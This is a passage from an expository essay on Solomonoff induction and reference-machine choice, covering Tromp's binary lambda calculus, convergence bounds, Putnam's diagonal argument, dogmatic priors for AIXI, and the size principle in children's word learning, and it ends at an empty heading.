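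To find the actual numbers, one has to choose particular machines and write interpreters for them. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* calls this concrete algorithmic information theory, because its theorems have specific bounds where others have an unnamed constant. The best-known example is a language that the computer scientist John Tromp invented in 2004 and presented in a conference paper, *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006). It is a binary code for the lambda calculus, a notation in which every program is a function and the only operation is to apply one function to another. The code has just three ingredients: 00 starts a function, 01 applies one term to another, and a run of 1s ending in a 0 stands for a variable. Tromp, in *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives complete programs with their lengths:

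| What the program does | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Copies its input | 4 |
| Prints 65,536 ones | 55 |
| Prints a 1 for every prime number and a 0 for every other number | 167 |
| Interprets binary lambda calculus itself | 232 |
| Interprets Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny language with eight commands | 829 |

The last program, a Brainfuck interpreter, is written in a version of Tromp's language that reads and writes whole bytes. With it, Tromp's language can print anything Brainfuck can using at most 829 more bits, if each Brainfuck command counts as eight bits. Tromp leaves writing an interpreter for his language in Brainfuck as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers", so the bound is known in only one direction.

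These sizes fit Kolmogorov's guess, but Tromp designed the language to make such constants small, and they are larger in less compact languages. The interpreter that takes 232 bits in binary lambda calculus takes 650 bytes (5,200 bits) in the C version on the website of the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs.

Constants of this size are much larger than the differences in complexity between simple concepts. With three features, a concept of beads is an 8-bit string. In Tromp's language, a 4-bit copying program followed by the string itself makes a 12-bit input that prints the string. No program in the language is shorter than 4 bits, so the complexities of all 256 concepts lie within 8 bits of each other. A constant of 829 bits therefore allows either "red" or "odd number of features" to be the simpler concept.

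Longer strings make the constant irrelevant only if their complexity grows with their length. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, which uses LISP and Python as its example, sets the constant aside as irrelevant for long enough strings, and this holds for most strings. With twenty features, a typical concept has a complexity of about a million bits, and 829 bits is less than 0.1% of that. But "red" and "odd number of features" still have short programs. Adding features lengthens their strings without adding much to either complexity, so the constant can still outweigh the difference between the two. The same applies to the concepts that people find natural, which are mostly of this simple kind.

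However, an interpreter's length is only an upper bound on how far two machines disagree. The theorem allows two languages to rank all the short strings alike even if the interpreter between them is very long.

### Agreement on very short strings

*A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) notes that the invariance theorem leaves open how the values on two machines converge as strings grow, "particularly at the beginning", but that people can still study the difference on actual machines. File compression, the usual tool, is little help because short strings are hard to compress in practice. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) notes this difficulty and acknowledges that the theorem's constant can be arbitrarily large and can greatly affect estimates for short strings.

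Delahaye and Zenil instead ran every small program of a given type and counted the outputs. If the output frequencies follow Solomonoff's prior, a string that appears half as often as another should be about one bit more complex.

In the experiment that Delahaye and Zenil describe, one model consists of the 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and the other of the 256 elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, every cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Each Turing machine started once on a tape of zeros and once on a tape of ones. Each automaton started once with a single 1 among zeros and once with a single 0 among ones. After 30 steps, the researchers counted how often each three-bit string appeared.

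The Turing machines produced 000 with a frequency of 0.436 and 001 with a frequency of 0.003. For the automata, the figures were 0.016 and 0.004. Both models put 000 and 111 first, 010 and 101 next, and the other four strings last. Treating the frequencies as a prior gives each model's prediction of a third bit from the first two:

| First two bits | Likelier third bit | Its probability, Turing machines | Its probability, cellular automata |
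|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 99% | 80% |
| 01 | 0 | 77% | 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 77% | 64% |
| 11 | 1 | 99% | 86% |

Turing machines and automata are rather different kinds of computer, but the priors based on them both favour continuing a run and continuing an alternation, so neither favours a grue-like switch after 00. After two zeros, the odds that the next digit is also zero are about 145 to 1 under the Turing machine prior and 4 to 1 under the automaton prior, so a learner would need more evidence to change its mind with the Turing machine prior.

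The perfect match is less impressive than it sounds. Starting every machine on both zeros and ones nearly guarantees that a string and its complement get similar frequencies. Delahaye and Zenil also group each string with its mirror image, assuming the two are equally complex, which leaves only three groups of three-bit strings. Two random rankings of three groups match one time in six. Strings of length four are a stronger test, because they fall into six groups, which can be ranked in 720 ways. An earlier paper, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), reports that the two models' frequencies converge at that length too, and that data from several real-world sources have approximately the same distribution.

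*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) extended the count to Turing machines with five states and two symbols, of which there are more than ten trillion. This produced about a thousand times as many strings as the earlier work. Nobody then knew how long a five-state machine could run before halting, so the researchers chose a cutoff and treated slower machines as never halting. They compared the new frequencies with those from smaller machines and found that the estimates depended much less on the number of machines than one might have feared. But both sets contained the same type of machine, so the comparison does not test whether the estimates would hold in a different language.

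*Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), which offers these estimates to psychologists as a practical measure, reports that they correlate strongly with results from ordinary compression programs on longer strings of a few hundred to about a thousand bits, where both methods work. It also reports a correlation between the outputs of very different models of computation, though it notes that the invariance theorem gives no reason to expect this for short strings.

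The evidence seems to support the view that familiar machines share a bias, at least towards runs and alternations. The theorem alone would have allowed almost any bias. But the researchers chose models that people already regarded as simple and standard, and they weighted all machines of a given size equally. Changing those weights would change the prior. A survey of machines like V20 would also show wide agreement, but the shared bias would be towards ones after ten zeros.

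## How much data makes the choice of machine stop mattering?

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior can argue that enough data will correct a bad choice of machine, so they need not show that familiar machines share a bias. Neth calls this the convergence reply. On this view, the machine is only a starting point, and learners who start from different machines come to make the same predictions. Some of the theorems behind the reply limit a learner's total error, so they apply to finite samples. Another guarantees that learners eventually agree but gives no limit on how much data this takes.

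### Dominance and regret

All of these theorems rest on a property called dominance. One prior dominates another if it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Any Solomonoff prior dominates any other, and the fraction is 2^−|t|, where |t| is the length of the interpreter. It also dominates every computable source, meaning any rule for generating data, possibly with an element of chance, whose probabilities a program can calculate. If the source μ has weight w in the prior, then for every string x

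M_U(x) ≥ w μ(x)

because M_U(x) is a sum that includes w μ(x), and none of its terms is negative.

To apply this to predictions, we can score a learner by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing, an even chance costs 1 bit, and a chance of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits. The learner's successive predictions multiply to M_U(x), so its total loss on x is −log M_U(x). Taking logarithms in the inequality gives

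total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of μ + log(1/w)

The learner's excess loss is called its regret, and Sterkenburg stresses that the bound on it holds for every sequence, whatever its source. A learner that gives the right source a weight of 2^−10 loses at most 10 bits more than someone who knew the source from the start, however long the string is. Likewise, a learner using U loses at most |t| bits more than a learner using V.

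But a small total can conceal a terrible prediction. In the previous section, V had a one-bit program for ten zeros followed by ones and needed one extra bit to run U's programs. A learner using V can therefore never fall more than 1 bit behind a learner using U. Suppose that every emerald is green, and that the programs for the two patterns supply all the weight on ten zeros:

| Learner | Loss on the first ten zeros | Loss on the eleventh | Total |
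|---|---|---|---|
| uses U | 10 bits | almost 0 | 10 bits |
| uses V | 1 bit | 10 bits | 11 bits |

The learner using V predicted the first ten emeralds so well that it could be almost certain of the wrong colour for the eleventh and still stay within the bound.

### Bounds on error

If the data really do come from μ, Solomonoff's bound of 1978 limits the errors more directly. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, give it in this form:

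expected total of (M_U's probability of a 0 − μ's probability of a 0)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w)

For a weight of 2^−10, the right-hand side is about 3.5. A prediction that is off by a half or more adds at least a quarter to the total, so the learner can expect fewer than 14 such predictions, however long the sequence. It can expect fewer than 350 that are off by a tenth or more. Hutter and Muchnik also show that the number of large errors is unlikely to far exceed the bound on its expected value. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The expected number of predictions with an error of at least ε is then at most ln(1/w)/ε, and the chance that the number reaches (ln(1/w) + c)/ε is at most e^(−c/2), which is under 1% for c = 10.

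If the data are deterministic, the previous section's limit applies, and the learner makes at most about one error for each bit of the shortest program that generates the data. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that if this program has more than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors in the first m predictions. For example, the limit guarantees nothing for a learner with ten examples of a rule that takes thirty bits to write.

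### Merging of opinions

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem about eventual agreement in 1962. It requires the learner's prior to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true source. This condition is called absolute continuity, and dominance guarantees it. When it holds, then with probability one under the source, the largest difference between the learner's and the source's probabilities for any event, given the data so far, shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

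"Any event" covers the whole future as well as the next observation. No number of green emeralds can rule out a grue-like pattern that switches later, but the total weight of all the patterns that switch after the nth emerald shrinks towards zero as n grows, because the weights of infinitely many patterns have a finite sum. A learner that sees only green emeralds therefore becomes nearly certain that no switch is coming. Since any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, each learner is also certain, by its own prior, that the two will come to agree. The theorem gives no rate, so it guarantees nothing about any particular number of examples.

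### Counting examples

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how much evidence each one provides. Suppose the prior favors a wrong concept over the right one by 10 bits, or odds of 1,024 to 1. Each example multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two concepts give its label, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the evidence in bits. If each example provides 0.5 bits in favor of the right concept, the odds are even after 20 examples, compared with 100 examples at 0.1 bits each. Reaching 99% confidence in the right concept takes another 6.6 bits, for totals of about 34 and 167 examples.

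The beads show where such values could come from. "Red" and "odd number of features" disagree about four of the eight kinds, so half of all randomly chosen beads give a learner no evidence about which is right. A random bead gives about 0.5 bits of evidence on average if 22% of the labels are wrong, and about 0.1 bits if 37% are wrong. Luck also matters a good deal. After 20 beads at the lower error rate, about one learner in seven would still hold odds of more than 30 to 1 in favour of the wrong concept.

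With perfect labels, the first object on which two concepts disagree rules out the wrong one, however strongly the choice of machine favored it. If they disagree about one object in a thousand, a random sample needs 693 objects to have an even chance of including one they disagree about.

Switching machines can change the head start of one concept over another by at most the lengths of the two interpreters added together. For U and V, that is 1 + 24 = 25 bits. The table applies the same division to this shift and to two of the interpreter lengths from the previous section, treated as head starts:

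| Head start of the wrong concept | Examples to reach even odds at 0.5 bits each | At 0.1 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 20 | 100 |
| 25 bits (the shift between U and V) | 50 | 250 |
| 829 bits (Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter) | 1,658 | 8,290 |
| 5,200 bits (the interpreter for his language in C) | 10,400 | 52,000 |

The last two rows are pessimistic estimates of the data needed, because an interpreter's length is only an upper bound. Still, thousands of examples is a small number for a statistician with a large data set, but a child learns the word "dog" from far fewer.

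If the two concepts agree on everything the learner sees, the examples don't change the odds between them, so the odds stay where the prior set them and never become even. This happens with "green" and "grue" before time t, and with "red" and "red if large, white if small" when the learner sees only large beads.

### The short run

Neth cites the philosopher Adam Elga for the point that long-run convergence does not remove worries about subjectivity in the short run. After seeing ten green emeralds, one Solomonoff learner predicts that the next will be green and another predicts blue. The convergence theorems apply equally to both learners, so they can't be a reason to prefer either prediction.

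Philosophers had a milder version of this discussion about Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. One family of Carnap's methods gives the probability that the next bit is 1 as (k + λ/2)/(n + λ), where k of the n bits so far were 1s and a larger λ makes the learner respond more slowly to data. Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis recounts that Carnap allowed that reasonable people might differ over λ. Richard Jeffrey thought this would be a failure "so mild as not to deserve the name", provided that experience outweighed the differences. The effect of λ depends on n. After ten zeros, a learner with λ = 2 gives the next bit an 8% chance of being 1, and a learner with λ = 100 gives it 45%. After ten thousand zeros, the figures are 0.01% and 0.5%.

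People rarely seem to have only ten observations, because what they learned earlier also counts as data. A defender of convergence can give this reply, but must then explain what people learned earlier and from which starting point. The defender also concedes that a learner who has seen only the ten emeralds has no answer to someone who predicts blue.

### Sequences without agreement

Carnap's methods with different values of λ come to agree on every sequence, whereas Solomonoff predictors come to agree only with probability one, which allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Sterkenburg reports a theorem from his thesis that for every pair of Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

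An earlier result by Hutter and Muchnik shows that a universal prior can go wrong even on tosses of a fair coin, where the correct probability is always one half. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test of randomness a computer could run, such as having the right long-run proportion of 1s. Hutter and Muchnik choose one such sequence, roughly the first in dictionary order, and construct an extra component r for it. For any universal prior M, an equal mixture of M and r is also universal. They prove that on this sequence either M or the mixture, or both, keeps missing one half by more than a fixed margin, and that the misses never become rare. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, reports a later result by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that every Solomonoff predictor fails on some Martin-Löf random sequence, and extends the failures from the fair coin to a wider class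 of sources.

Such sequences have probability zero, and no program generates them. On any computable sequence, both predictors converge to the truth and therefore to each other. A learner with few examples can reasonably ignore the exceptions, since it has more pressing problems. But ignoring them assumes that a computable source produces the data. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarks that, as far as he knows, Nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

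### Putnam's diagonal argument and Neth's dilemma

Requiring the learner to be computable causes more trouble. Hilary Putnam argued against Carnap in 1963 that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, we can construct a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we calculate the probability that the method gives to a 1, then write down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A program can do this if the method is computable, so the sequence is computable too. Yet the method never gives the correct next bit more than an even chance, so the probability it gives to the first n bits is at most 2^−n.

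We can construct a sequence that Carnap's rule with λ = 2 predicts badly by always writing the symbol it gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The rule first gives a 1 probability 1/2, so we write 0. It then gives a 1 probability 1/3, so we write 1. The next two probabilities of a 1 are 1/2 and 2/5, so we write 0 and then 1. The result is the simple alternating sequence 010101…, but the rule can't learn the alternation because it only counts symbols.

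Solomonoff's prior escapes this construction because no program can calculate it. Sterkenburg argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that the escape is only partial. We can approximate the prior probability of a string from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and a second diagonal argument shows that we cannot approximate this ratio from below. Successive estimates can still converge to the right prediction, but they may move away from it along the way.

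Neth combines these facts into a dilemma. Defenders of the prior appeal to convergence when critics object that it depends on the machine, and to computable approximations when critics object that nobody can compute it. But the approximations need not converge with one another. By Putnam's argument, each one gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The two are then not absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so the theorem on merging does not apply to them.

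Two learners can end up far apart even after seeing the same data. Suppose one uses Carnap's rule with λ = 2, and the other gives half its prior weight to the same rule and half to the hypothesis that the bits alternate for ever, starting with 0. After twenty alternating bits, the second learner is more than 99.9999% sure of the next bit, while the first is still at 50%. As the alternation continues, the second learner's probability that it will last for ever approaches one, but the first learner's stays at zero. According to a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that Neth cites, a prior that is not absolutely continuous with respect to another must give positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

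The choice of machine can produce the same effect. On the version of V20 from the previous section with a million built-in switches, "all zeros" needs 1,000,010 bits, so a learner that approximates the prior by trying only programs of up to 1,000 bits leaves it out. After 1,010 green emeralds, no pattern on the learner's list fits the data. On U, "all zeros" needs only 10 bits, so the same approximation includes it from the start.

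Defenders could resist the dilemma by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth answers that this would be a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. They could also say that the incomputable prior is their real opinion and the approximation is just a tool for reporting it, but Neth doubts that any physical reasoner can hold an incomputable opinion. Or they could keep increasing the computing budget as data arrive. Sterkenburg answers that if a program can decide when to stop each calculation, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide, the prior is not really attainable.

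The dilemma is a serious problem for claims of universality, but it does not affect the regret bound, which holds for any weighted average of predictors, including computable ones. The sample sizes above therefore still apply to a computable learner if the true concept is on its list.

### Learners that choose what they observe

So far, the learner has had no say in which examples it gets. Leike and Hutter study what happens when it does. Their subject is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, which puts a Solomonoff-style prior on environments. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses its actions to maximise expected total reward, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can do this agent lasting harm, using what they call the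 dogmatic prior. Its construction goes as follows:

1. Choose any policy that a program could carry out, such as "eat only red berries".
2. Take an ordinary universal prior ξ over environments, and define a new environment ν. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. After the first departure from the policy, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
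3. Mix the two as ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, with a small ε such as 0.01. The mixture is still universal, because it includes ξ with positive weight.
4. Let the agent follow the policy. Since ν and ξ agree about everything it then observes, the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of ν.
5. Compare the agent's options. Departing from the policy earns nothing if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. Following the policy is worth whatever ξ predicts for it. If that is more than 0.01, the agent follows the policy.

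An agent that expects 0.05 from red berries will therefore never try a white one, even if white berries would give it the maximum reward. Its prior is only mildly biased by the standards of the earlier table. Odds of 100 to 1 are less than 7 bits, so 14 examples each giving 0.5 bits of evidence would cancel them, and one rewarding white berry would refute ν. But because the agent never tries a white berry, it never gets any evidence against ν.

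A dogmatic prior can do severe harm even in simple tasks. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. Such a prior can keep the agent following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The problem can also arise when the prior doesn't include all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to narrower classes by pairing each environment with a second one that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but punishes any departure from it.

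One reply is that the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the truth, and only its beliefs about untried actions can stay wrong. An agent that cares only about the next reward also avoids the problem in prediction tasks, because the prospect of later losses doesn't affect its choices. Leike and Hutter mention another exception, for environments where the agent can always recover from a mistake, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

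We could call the machine behind a dogmatic prior unnatural and require any acceptable machine to have short interpreters to and from some standard one, but this would give little protection against simple dogmas, and someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The requirement would exclude some bad machines, such as one Leike and Hutter construct that scrambles an agent's first m actions with m random bits, so that those actions seem to make no difference. Running the standard machine on that one takes m extra bits, whereas running it on the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 takes only 7. To run the dogmatic machine on the standard one, the interpreter has to include a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is simple.

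The most direct remedy is to make the agent explore. Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration to a Bayesian agent, and its average performance converges to the best possible whichever machine it uses. However, it must sometimes take actions to which it assigns a very high probability of being extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration is much less risky for a learner that only asks for labels. If it picks one question in ten at random, and each random question provides 0.5 bits of evidence while the others provide none, a 10-bit head start takes about 200 questions to overcome.

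## How does the prior decide how general a learned concept is?

A child learning the word "dog" mostly sees positive examples, because people point at dogs and say the word but seldom point at a cat to say that it isn't one. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, discuss a made-up word, "fep", applied to a dalmatian. The word could mean dalmatian, dog or animal. These concepts differ in abstraction level, or how general they are, and each more general concept contains the narrower ones.

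"Red" and "odd number of features" each had members the other lacked, so a positive example could refute either one. But no dalmatian can refute "dog" or "animal", because every dalmatian is both. If people can learn the narrow meaning, "dalmatian", from dalmatians alone, they must do it without a counterexample to the broader meanings.

### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation is that three dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant dog. Suppose that the learner's world contains 10 dalmatians, 40 dogs (including the dalmatians) and 400 animals (including the dogs). A teacher picks examples at random from the members of the concept, and may pick the same one twice. If the concept has s members, any particular member has a 1/s chance of being the next example, so the likelihood of n examples is

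P(d | h) = (1/s)^n

provided that they all belong to the concept. If any of them doesn't, the likelihood is 0. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

Let the prior be 0.05 for dalmatian, 0.80 for dog and 0.15 for animal. After one dalmatian, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.05/10 = 0.005, 0.80/40 = 0.02 and 0.15/400 = 0.000375. Dividing each by their total, 0.025375, gives posteriors of about 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01. The table adds the results after three dalmatians, and for two other priors:

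| Prior for dalmatian, dog, animal | After one dalmatian | After three dalmatians |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.20, **0.79**, 0.01 | **0.80**, 0.20, under 0.01 |
| one third each | **0.78**, 0.20, 0.02 | **0.98**, 0.02, under 0.01 |
| 0.01, 0.04, 0.95 | 0.23, 0.23, **0.54** | **0.94**, 0.06, under 0.01 |

The prior determines which level the learner favours after one example, but after three examples all the learners favour "dalmatian". They agree this soon because their priors are fairly mild and the evidence is strong. Each dalmatian multiplies the odds of "dalmatian" over "dog" by 40/10 = 4, which is 2 bits of evidence, and the odds of "dalmatian" over "animal" by 40.

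With the first prior, the combined probability of "dog" and "animal", and so the probability that a terrier is a fep, is 80% after one dalmatian and 20% after three. If the three examples are instead a dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt, "dalmatian" is ruled out, and "dog" is more than 5,000 times as probable as "animal".

The size principle favours small concepts, so without a suitable prior it would prevent generalisation. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every set of objects had the same prior probability, the best concept would always be the one that contained only the examples. For the eight kinds of bead, suppose that all 256 concepts have equal priors and that each kind in the concept is equally likely to supply the next example. After one red, plain, small bead, every other kind has a 43% probability of belonging. After three such beads, the probability falls to 23%, but it is still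 the same for every other kind, so the learner generalises no more readily to the red, plain, large bead than to the white, spotted, large one.

### Short names

The same calculation works in bits. A concept with prior probability P gets a name of −log P bits (base 2), so the first prior gives "dalmatian" a name of 4.3 bits, "dog" 0.3 and "animal" 2.7. Once the learner has named a concept, picking out one of its s members takes another log s bits per example, which is 3.3 bits for a dalmatian, 5.3 for a dog and 8.6 for an animal. The concept with the shortest total has the highest posterior:

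| Concept | Name | Name and one dalmatian | Name and three dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|
| dalmatian | 4.3 bits | 7.6 bits | 14.3 bits |
| dog | 0.3 bits | 5.6 bits | 16.3 bits |
| animal | 2.7 bits | 11.4 bits | 28.7 bits |

Short names for concepts at one level of generality therefore act as a prior in favour of that level. If a reference machine has a built-in instruction for "dog" but has to spell out "dalmatian" as "dog, white, with black spots", a learner using it would start at the level of dogs. A learner would start with breeds if the machine instead had short codes for them and needed a long list of breeds to define "dog".

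In the table, "dog" has a 4-bit head start over "dalmatian", which two dalmatians are enough to cancel. If a different machine gave "dog" a 25-bit head start, it would take 13 dalmatians to cancel it.

The sizes also depend on the learner's ontology. If a learner's world has 20 breeds of dog and the learner thinks of a teacher as picking a breed rather than an individual, "dalmatian" has one member and "dog" has 20. Each dalmatian then gives 4.3 bits in favour of the narrow concept, up from 2. Xu and Tenenbaum did not know the true number of dogs in the world, let alone the number a learner has in mind, so they estimated sizes from people's similarity judgments.

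### Examples that come from elsewhere

The coincidence is suspicious only if the examples come from the concept itself, an assumption known as strong sampling. Suppose instead that the learner picks animals without knowing what "fep" means and asks whether each one is a fep, which is called weak sampling. The chance that it picks a given dalmatian is then the same whatever the word means, and the answer is "yes" under all three concepts. The likelihoods are therefore equal and cancel in Bayes' rule. With the first prior, the learner still gives 0.05 to dalmatian, 0.80 to dog and 0.15 to animal, however many dalmatians it sees.

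Under weak sampling, positive examples that fit all the nested concepts "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" don't change the ratios between their prior probabilities, just as emeralds examined before time t can't separate "green" from "grue". A learner that asks only about dalmatians therefore can't tell the concepts apart. Asking about a terrier would help, because "yes" would rule out "dalmatian" and "no" would rule out both "dog" and "animal".

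People seem to take into account who chose the examples. In a companion study, Xu and Tenenbaum showed adults and preschool children computer-drawn objects that fell into nested classes. In one condition, the experimenter picked three very similar objects and called each of them a fep. In the other, the experimenter picked only the first, then offered a sticker to any child who could point to two more. The children chose objects much like the first, so both conditions produced essentially the same three labelled examples. Learners in the first condition applied the word only to the narrow class, while those in the second extended it to the broader one. A learner that used only the objects and their labels would treat the two conditions alike.

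### Experiments with Mr. Frog

Xu and Tenenbaum's main experiments tested almost exactly the dalmatian example. The first used 22 students and photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The students helped a puppet that spoke another language find objects. On each trial, a student saw one or three labelled examples, then picked the other members of the category from 24 test photographs. The three examples came from a narrow category (three dalmatians), an intermediate one (a dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt) or a broad one (a dalmatian, a toucan and a pig). Psychologists call these levels subordinate, basic and superordinate.

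Two further experiments each tested 36 three- and four-year-olds, using toys. In the first, children picked freely from all 24 objects, and the results were noisy. In the second, children answered a yes-or-no question about each of ten objects. The table shows the percentage of matching test objects to which the adults and the second group of children extended the word. If the example was a dalmatian, for instance, a labrador would be a basic-level match and a cat would be a superordinate match.

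| Examples | Adults, basic-level matches | Adults, superordinate matches | Children, basic-level matches | Children, superordinate matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one object | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| three of one subordinate kind | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| three of one basic kind | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| three of one superordinate kind | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The adults' drop from 76% to 16% is close to the drop from 80% to 20% in the worked example, partly because of the numbers chosen for the example. The size principle predicts the direction of the change. A learner that only rules out concepts would show no change, because two more dalmatians rule out nothing.

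The last experiment also tested a simpler explanation, that children respond to how often they hear a word with a certain kind of object. In the one-object condition, the experimenter labelled the same object three times, so both groups heard the word equally often. The children narrowed its meaning only when they saw three different objects. Strong sampling predicts this result, because repeating a label for one object gives no new sample from the concept.

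Xu and Tenenbaum also fitted a Bayesian model to the averages. They asked the adults to rate the similarity of pairs of objects, and used a standard clustering method to turn the ratings into a tree of nested groups. Every group except two tiny ones below the subordinate level was a hypothesis. They used a group's average internal dissimilarity as a measure of its size, and gave it a higher prior the more it stood out from the next larger group. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' choices. When Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the prior of the basic-level groups by ten, the correlation rose to 0.99.

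The correlation of 0.99 is less decisive than it looks, because it comes from twelve averages, many of them near 0 or 100%, and one adjustable parameter. The failures of simpler models are more informative. Without the size principle, the model reproduces the gradual fall-off after one example but does not narrow its generalizations after three. A version that uses only the most probable hypothesis narrows correctly after three examples but makes all-or-nothing judgments after one, whereas people's judgments are graded.

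### One dalmatian at a time

The adults had seen the three dalmatians side by side, whereas a child outside the laboratory usually meets one at a time. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, argued that seeing them together could explain the narrowing even if the adults inferred nothing about how the examples were sampled. When similar things are next to each other, people compare them closely and remember the details they share, such as spots.

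Spencer and colleagues first repeated the original task with 19 adults and found the same pattern: people chose 48% of the basic-level matches after one example and 11% after three subordinate examples shown together. When they showed the three examples in sequence to 20 other adults, for one second each, the pattern reversed. People now chose 31% of the basic-level matches after one example and 53% after three. A third experiment showed six examples in sequence at a single place on the screen. By the size principle, six dalmatians should favor "dalmatian" over "dog" far more strongly than three do, with odds of 256 to 1 under the first prior in the worked example. But people chose 52% of the basic-level matches after six examples and 40% after one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

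The experiments that seemed to seriously challenge the size principle as an account of people also differed from the original in the order of the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum had shown adults the single examples first, whereas Spencer and colleagues began with the sets of several examples in their two experiments with sequential presentation. They had checked this change separately, with the examples side by side, and concluded that it did not undermine the effect. But in their table, the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points in the first experiment to 8 and 4 points in the two checks.

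Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, tested the order and the timing together. They ran 12 online experiments with 50 people each, varying whether the examples appeared together or in sequence, which trials came first, whether the trials came in blocks, and whether Mr. Frog used the same word for the single object and the set of three. They measured the narrowing by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

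| | Examples shown together | Examples shown in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Single examples first | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.24 to 1.43 |
| Sets of three first | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

So with either kind of presentation, narrowing is strong if the single examples come first and disappears if they come last. In an analysis that also included the earlier studies, only the order reliably predicted the size of the effect.

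Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have just seen three chili peppers treat the next one as a fourth example, even though the experimenter means it as a fresh start. Four examples should narrow the meaning slightly more than three, which could even explain a small reversal. In the worked example, the probability that a terrier is a fep would drop from 20% to 6%. But Lewis and Frank acknowledge that the order mattered just as much when the single pepper had a different name, which ought to signal a new concept. They propose that people paid little attention to the names. They call their account of why the reversal appeared with sequential presentation "highly speculative".

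Xu and Tenenbaum's original finding is hard to dismiss as a product of trial order. Adults who saw one dalmatian and later three may have inferred that the experimenter wanted a different answer the second time. But in the experiments with toys, each child saw either single examples or sets of three, and those who saw three still narrowed the word's meaning.

The dispute has continued over models. In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues simulated word learning with a dynamic neural field, a model of how patterns of activity in a population of neurons sharpen or spread. When similar objects appear together, their activity patterns inhibit each other and become narrower, which narrows the model's generalisation. The neural model reproduces the reversal under sequential presentation, which the Bayesian model cannot do under any sampling assumption. For weak sampling,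 Jenkins and colleagues used a likelihood of 1/s regardless of the number of examples, which suits the sticker experiment, where only the first example came from someone who knew the word. The neural model also scored better on the experiment with six examples, to which neither model had been tuned. The Bayesian model did worse on that experiment than a model that gave every choice a probability of one half.

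The neural model has 19 adjustable parameters and the Bayesian model has two, although the scoring method penalised the neural model for its parameters. A bigger limitation is that all the data come from Spencer and colleagues' three experiments. Timing and trial order changed together in those experiments, so a better fit to the data cannot show that timing was the cause.

Longer gaps between examples may matter more than one-second displays. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell had adults learn words by encountering their referents in separate situations. After three dalmatians, the adults still mostly took the word to mean "dog", and showing them five made no difference. The size principle could be consistent with this result if people forget the earlier examples or have a very strong prior for "dog", but it would then explain little about how they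 learn narrow words in ordinary life.

Speakers can give learners evidence that a series of similar objects does not. Wang and Trueswell (2019) found that some children learned subordinate meanings across situations when they also heard "It's a kind of dog." In Bayesian terms, that remark rules out "dog" and "animal" as meanings of the new word, whatever the learner assumes about how the examples were sampled. Choe and Papafragou (2023), in *The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference*, also treat subordinate nouns as learned by working out what a speaker means.

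### The basic level

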